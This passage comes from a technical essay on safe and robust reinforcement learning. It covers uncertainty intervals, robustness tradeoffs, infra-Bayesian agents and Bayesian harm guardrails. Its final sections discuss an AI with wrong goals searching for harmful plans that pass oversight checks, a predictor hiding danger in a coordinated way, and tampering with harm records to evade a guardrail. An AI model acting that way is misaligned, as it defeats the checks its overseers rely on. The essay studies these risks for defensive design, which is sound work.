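where the strength $n$ is the number of earlier observations that the old bound counts for. Each bound has a higher and a lower strength, and the method uses the lower one when the new data conflict with the old intervals.

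The strength normally grows with every observation, so the intervals adapt slowly when the environment changes. Suppose the upper bound on a probability is 0.06 with a strength of 10,000, and the true probability jumps to 0.95. After 1,000 typical new observations, the bound rises only to 0.14. If the agent caps the strength at 100 and updates after every 100 observations, the same data raise the bound to 0.949.

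An experiment tested this on a chain of 30 states in which one action usually moves the agent forward and another usually sends it back to the start. The two actions swapped probabilities after a set number of attempts, ranging from 100 to 100,000. Only the interval method found the best policy both before and after the swap, and a lower cap made it adapt faster. It also needed some random exploration, because an agent that never tries an action can't discover that its effect has changed. The experiment left out intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality because the guarantees of those intervals "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes.

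The interval method has no coverage guarantee to replace them. In the example with the cap, the interval halves in width with every update and soon becomes much narrower than 100 observations can justify. Suilen and colleagues say that conflicting data can widen an interval. But when an action has only two outcomes, as in the chain, their published formula uses the lower strength for both bounds, so the interval moves without widening.

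### The cost of noticing late

In the chain, an agent that adapts slowly only returns to the start more often, but in an environment with traps it may not survive long enough to adapt. Suppose near misses normally occur on 1% of steps and irreversible disasters never occur. After a change, near misses occur on 10% of steps and disasters on 0.5%. An agent that retreats at the first near miss has about a 5% chance of a disaster before it sees any near miss, but in normal conditions it would retreat needlessly about once every 100 steps.

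An agent that waits for more evidence of a change has fewer false alarms but takes more risk. A standard approximation from change detection theory implies that limiting false alarms to one in 10,000 steps delays detection by at least about 64 steps on average. The chance of a disaster in 64 steps is 27%. With one false alarm in a million steps, the delay is about 96 steps and the chance is 38%.

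These figures assume that near misses give a warning and that the agent's fallback still works after the change. If the first sign of a change is a disaster, online checking comes too late, and the agent is protected only if its uncertainty set already included that change.

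## What does relaxing the worst case do to the safety guarantee?

Prior knowledge and data shrink the uncertainty set, so the agent loses less performance by being cautious. But each piece of knowledge is also an assumption, and a safety theorem limits the chance of failure only if its assumptions are true.

### The risk that the theorem leaves out

Let $F$ be the event that a guarantee fails, and $A$ the statement that all its assumptions are true. Then

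$$\Pr[F]=\Pr[F\mid A]\Pr[A]+\Pr[F\mid\neg A]\Pr[\neg A]\;\le\;\delta+\Pr[\neg A].$$

A theorem establishes only that $\Pr[F\mid A]\le\delta$. The chance that the assumptions are false, $\Pr[\neg A]$, doesn't appear in it.

Making $\delta$ smaller increases the radius only slightly, because the radius grows with the square root of $\log(1/\delta)$. The table shows this for the three-state example with 100 observations. The last column adds a 1% chance that the assumptions are false.

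| $\delta$ | Radius | Guaranteed value (true value 6) | Limit on the total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 4.34 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 4.03 | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 3.51 | 1.01% |
| 0.000001 | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.0001% |

At $\delta=0.0001$, the 1% chance that the model is wrong is a hundred times larger than $\delta$. Reducing $\delta$ further, to one in a million, lowers the guaranteed value by another 0.4 but barely changes the total risk.

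The wider ball protects against small errors in the assumptions. If the true probabilities have drifted by an L1 distance of up to 0.16 since the agent collected its data, a ball of radius 0.50 still contains the true model with probability at least 90%. It gives no such protection against large errors, such as a missing type of accident.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same equation to estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

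The evidence they collect suggests that one in a thousand is optimistic. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors. The doubt can be much larger in safe reinforcement learning, as Fiedler and colleagues' findings about SafeOpt show.

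One could object that doubt about an argument might equally mean that the risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. The objection is stronger when $\delta$ is 0.1, because methods based on Hoeffding's inequality usually fail much less often than they are allowed to.

Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can remove the doubt completely, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. If a controller and a separate emergency stop each have an independent 1% chance of resting on a false assumption, the chance that both do is one in 10,000. The emergency stop adds much less protection if engineers designed both with the same faulty simulator.

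### What each kind of guarantee assumes

The guarantees in this field differ in what a designer must believe to rely on them.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it assumes | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a fixed set | The bound holds with certainty | The true model is in the set, and noise stays within a hard limit | A model outside the set, or one disturbance above the limit |
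| Frequentist | The bound holds for at least $1-\delta$ of repeated datasets | The model class and the noise assumptions are right, and conditions stay the same | Dependent data treated as independent, a norm bound that is too small, or a later change |
| Bayesian | The bound has posterior probability of at least $1-\delta$ | The prior and the model class are right | A wrong prior when data are scarce, or a true model outside the class |
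| Average over simulators | The average cost over the simulators is within the limit | The real environment is no worse than the average simulated one | A harsher real environment, even one that the simulators include |

### What robustness costs in performance

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, criticise planning for the worst case alone. It can produce policies that are mediocre under every model, and the result depends heavily on an uncertainty set that designers often choose by rough rules. It also ignores the nominal model, which may be close to the truth. They propose to maximise a weighted sum,

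$$\lambda\,\rho(\pi,\bar P)+(1-\lambda)\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\rho(\pi,P),$$

where the first term is the return under the nominal model and the second is the worst-case return. When only the rewards are uncertain, their algorithm finds the best policies for all values of $\lambda$ in one pass. The designer can then look at the whole curve before choosing a point on it.

In their example, an operator decides at each stage whether to replace an ageing machine or keep running it at an uncertain cost. The policy that is best for the nominal costs has an expected nominal cost of 16.8 and a worst-case cost of 29.3, while the most robust policy has 18.8 and 25.7. Full robustness therefore raises the expected nominal cost by 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%. The first steps towards robustness add the least nominal cost for each unit taken off the worst case, because an operator who can choose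 between policies at random can always do at least as well as a straight line between these two policies on a plot of nominal against worst-case cost.

Robustness sometimes requires giving up almost no performance under the original model. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example in which the optimal policy for the original model does much worse after a small change in the environment. Another policy is almost as good under the original model and optimal after the change.

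Uncertain transitions make the compromise harder to compute. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, the agent can reach the same state by two routes. It can then take a safe action worth 5, or a risky one worth 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. If the nominal and worst-case returns are weighted equally, the risky action is better when the agent arrived by the route that the nominal model predicts, since 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. The other route leads to this state only in the worst case, so an agent that arrived that way can't affect the nominal return and should take the safe action. The best policy therefore has to depend on how the agent reached the state, which may make the problem intractable.

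A designer can also choose the radius by comparing gains and losses. Suppose a firm uses the guaranteed value in the running example to decide how much average output to promise its customers. Each unit that it could have promised but didn't costs 1, and promising more than the true average brings a penalty of $L$. With 100 observations that match the true probabilities, a radius of $r$ leaves $5r$ units unpromised. The standard formula limits the chance of a penalty to $24e^{-50r^2}$, so the firm minimises

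$$5r+24\,L\,e^{-50r^2}.$$

| Penalty $L$ | Best radius | Cost of unpromised output | Expected penalty from sampling error | Expected penalty from a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.9 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 2.7 | 0.09 | 100 |

Raising the penalty a thousandfold increases the best radius by less than half. But the last column, which assumes that a false assumption always leads to the penalty, grows in proportion to the penalty. At a penalty of 10,000, the expected loss from the doubt far exceeds the value of the 6 units of output, so the firm should promise nothing, as would an agent that assumed the unrestricted worst case. When the penalty is high enough, even a small doubt about the model justifies the extreme caution that the data had seemed to make unnecessary. The firm can avoid this caution only by reducing the doubt or the penalty.

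### How much data a robust policy needs

The size of the set also affects how much data an agent needs to find a good robust policy. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, study an agent that can sample the nominal model $\bar P$ in any state. The set contains every model $P$ whose divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|\bar P)$ from the nominal model is at most $r$ for each state and action. The designer fixes the radius $r$ in advance to allow for differences between training and deployment.

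In ordinary reinforcement learning, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues prove that for moderate radii, from $1-\gamma$ up to $\log(1/p_{\min})$, a robust agent needs at least this number multiplied by

$$\max\left\{1,\ \frac{r e^{r}}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{r^2(1-\gamma)}{p_{\min}}\right\},$$

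where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. They also prove upper bounds that match in several ranges. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$, the results are roughly as follows:

| KL radius | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 | The same as in ordinary reinforcement learning |
| 1 | About 30 times as much |
| 2.3 or more | About ten samples per state-action pair, whatever the precision |

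At a moderate radius, nature can make a rare bad outcome several times more likely, which magnifies any error in the agent's estimate of how rare it is. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, nature can make the worst possible next state certain. In the three-state example, a radius of 1.2 is enough to make the state worth 0 certain. The agent then needs to know only which next states are possible, which takes few samples to learn, but the guarantee has no practical value.

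The amount of data needed also depends on the shape of the set. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results for sets based on total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a radius of 0.5, the agent needs only about a fifth as much data as in ordinary reinforcement learning. For a chi-squared set with the same nominal radius, it needs about six to eight times as much. The two radii measure different things, so the sets are not the same size. Robustness doesn't always require more data, but protecting against rare events becoming more frequent often does.

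### Sets of priors

An agent can use a set of priors as a middle ground between the full worst case and a single prior, an approach statisticians call imprecise probability. The agent updates every prior in the set and judges each action by its lowest expected value under any of those priors. Conservative Bayesian inference does something similar for failure rates.

Suppose a designer gives the prior the weight of three observations but does not specify how to divide it among the three states. After ten typical observations, the expected value of the action lies between 4.6 and 6.9, depending on the prior. After 100 observations, the lower end rises to 5.8, so the choice of prior hardly matters. But if the prior had the weight of 100 observations, the lower end after ten observations would be 0.5. The method protects against a wrong division of the prior weight, but the designer still has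 to limit the total. These figures are averages over each posterior, so they aren't safe return estimates.

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses nested uncertainty sets, each with its own confidence level. For example, a designer may be 90% confident that the true model lies within an L1 distance of 0.4 of the nominal one, and have no idea where it lies otherwise. If the worst-case value is 4 within that distance and 0 outside it, the least favourable distribution that fits these beliefs gives an expected value of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6. The calculation thus includes the designer's doubt about the smaller set. Xu and Mannor show that the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP with a single uncertainty set.

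Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, is a more ambitious version of the idea. Ordinary Bayesian guarantees usually require one of the agent's hypotheses to describe the true environment fully, which is unrealistic when the environment is more complex than the agent or contains it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, the hypothesis that stock never exceeds five units leaves everything else open, so it represents the set of all environments in which this is true.

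Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind. It distinguishes uncertainty to which it can assign probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, to which it can't. It averages over the first and assumes the worst about the second. Each element of a hypothesis is a probability distribution $\mu$ with a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it values a return function $f$ at

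$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b.$$

When the agent makes an observation, the offset records the value the agent would have received if it had observed something else. Suppose model A predicts a green light with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.1, and the agent has no probabilities for the models. If the light is red, the agent gets 10. If it is green, the agent chooses between option X, worth 5 under A and 0 under B, and option Y, worth 3 under both.

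The light is green. An agent that compares only the worst cases from this point on chooses Y, because X could be worth 0. The infra-Bayesian agent values X at 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5 under A and at 0.1 × 0 + 9 = 9 under B, so X's lowest value is 5.5. The lowest value of Y is 3.7, so the agent chooses X. It would have planned the same choice before seeing the light. A green light is unlikely under B, so the outcome in that case has little effect on the plan's overall value.

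Aryal and colleagues' agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. It also chose optimally when its reward depended on a prediction of its own choice. These tests show that the mathematics can be implemented, but they contained no traps because they involved only single-step decisions with no changing state. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves regret bounds for a related problem. It leaves open when a low-regret algorithm can run efficiently and how to extend the results to reinforcement learning.

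A sceptic can object that a partial hypothesis may need almost as much detail as a full one before it is useful. If the hypothesis specifies too little, the agent assumes the worst about everything it can't predict, even though most of the world is not hostile. The hypothesis must also still be true, so partial descriptions weaken the assumptions but do not remove them.

### Guarding against the worst plausible hypothesis

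*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps a single prior over theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. A guardrail takes the highest of these probabilities among the plausible theories, rather than the average over the prior, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

To decide which theories are plausible, the system ranks them by posterior probability. A theory qualifies if its own probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all the theories above it. Suppose there are three:

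| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm is 0.008. With $\alpha=0.05$, the third theory doesn't qualify and the bound is 0.02. If $\alpha$ is lowered to 0.004, the theory qualifies and the bound rises to 0.5.

The theorem requires $\alpha<\delta\Pr[i^\star]$, where $\Pr[i^\star]$ is the prior probability of the true theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory then remains plausible at every time, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound. The proof uses the fact that if the data come from the true theory, the expected value of the inverse of that theory's posterior probability never rises, even if the data aren't independent. The chance that this inverse ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$, just as a gambler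 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. If the prior probability of the true theory is 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005, so in the table the guardrail has to count the third theory as plausible.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a large $\alpha$, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the rule did about as well as averaging over the posterior. The prior gave equal probability to 1,024 possible reward patterns, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005, well into the overcautious range. The threshold applies to each action separately, and a 10% risk per action compounds to 93% over 25 steps.

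The theorem fails if the true theory isn't on the list. An unsigned forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that checking this is circular, because verifying that the system's theories describe the world well enough is the safety problem that the bound was meant to solve. The check isn't entirely circular, since failed predictions can reveal a bad list without relying on the theorem. But successful predictions can't show that the list is right about harms that have never occurred. Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is included but spreads the prior more thinly. The designer must then lower $\alpha$, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

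Another difficulty is that the data contain only records of harm. Until someone or something tampers with those records, a theory that predicts them fits the data as well as one that predicts what really happens. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories remain plausible. If the theory that predicts what really happens counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

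The calculation also requires an accurate posterior over theories of the whole relevant world, which nobody can compute exactly. In a forum post about *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author agrees that obtaining such an oracle is the hard part. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to train a neural network to approximate the posterior, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. They worry that training might produce a predictor that hides danger in a coordinated way. Their theorem bounds the probability of this by

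$$C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. If the share is one in a million and training increases it at most a hundredfold, the bound is one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but have not measured either for a real system. They also state that safety is relative to the posterior, not the truth. If neither the data nor the prior reflects a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will miss it.

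### Should advanced AI face worst-case assumptions?

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often assume the worst case. They do so for several reasons, and an objection to one may not affect the others.

An AI system with the wrong goals could search for whatever its overseers have missed. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but would pass every check. A plan chosen at random is almost certainly safe. But a system that examines a million independent plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one harmful plan that would pass, and if such plans serve its goals best, it will choose one. A false assumption about a floor's friction may do no harm, because the error does not make the floor slippery. But when a capable system is searching for errors in the engineers' model, $\Pr[F\mid\neg A]$ in the equation at the start of the section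 can be close to 1.

Another reason to assume the worst case is generality. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a code that is secure in that case is also secure in easier ones. This reasoning holds even if such an eavesdropper is unlikely. Improbability is a stronger objection to a warning about one specific accident, but many unlikely accidents can add up. If a hundred independent accidents each have a probability of 0.5%, there is a 39% chance that at least one will happen.

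Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the Guaranteed Safe AI programme in 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe its design as a world model, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy could lead to them. The programme's supporters argue that passing tests can't prove a system safe. The guarantees may be probabilistic, and the world model may be a distribution over hypotheses, so the programme doesn't require a guarantee against the unrestricted worst case. It is an open question whether anyone can build such a system for an AI that acts in the world at large.

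The main argument against worst-case assumptions is that they often make the problem unsolvable. A policy that is acceptable in the worst case is acceptable in every other case, but there may be no such policy, as in the Heaven or Hell example. Any useful system therefore has to assume some regularity in the world. A guardrail that blocks nearly everything also gives its owner a reason to switch it off.

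Critics therefore ask which parts of the problem need a worst-case assumption. A designer could use ordinary statistics for things that do not respond to the safety check, such as the weather or the wear on a motor, and assume that a capable planner will find the most harmful errors in the model. This approach needs fewer assumptions than a full probabilistic model and lets the agent act more often than an unrestricted worst case would. But it is usually much harder to analyse than either, and the designer can still be wrong about which parts of the world will respond to the check.
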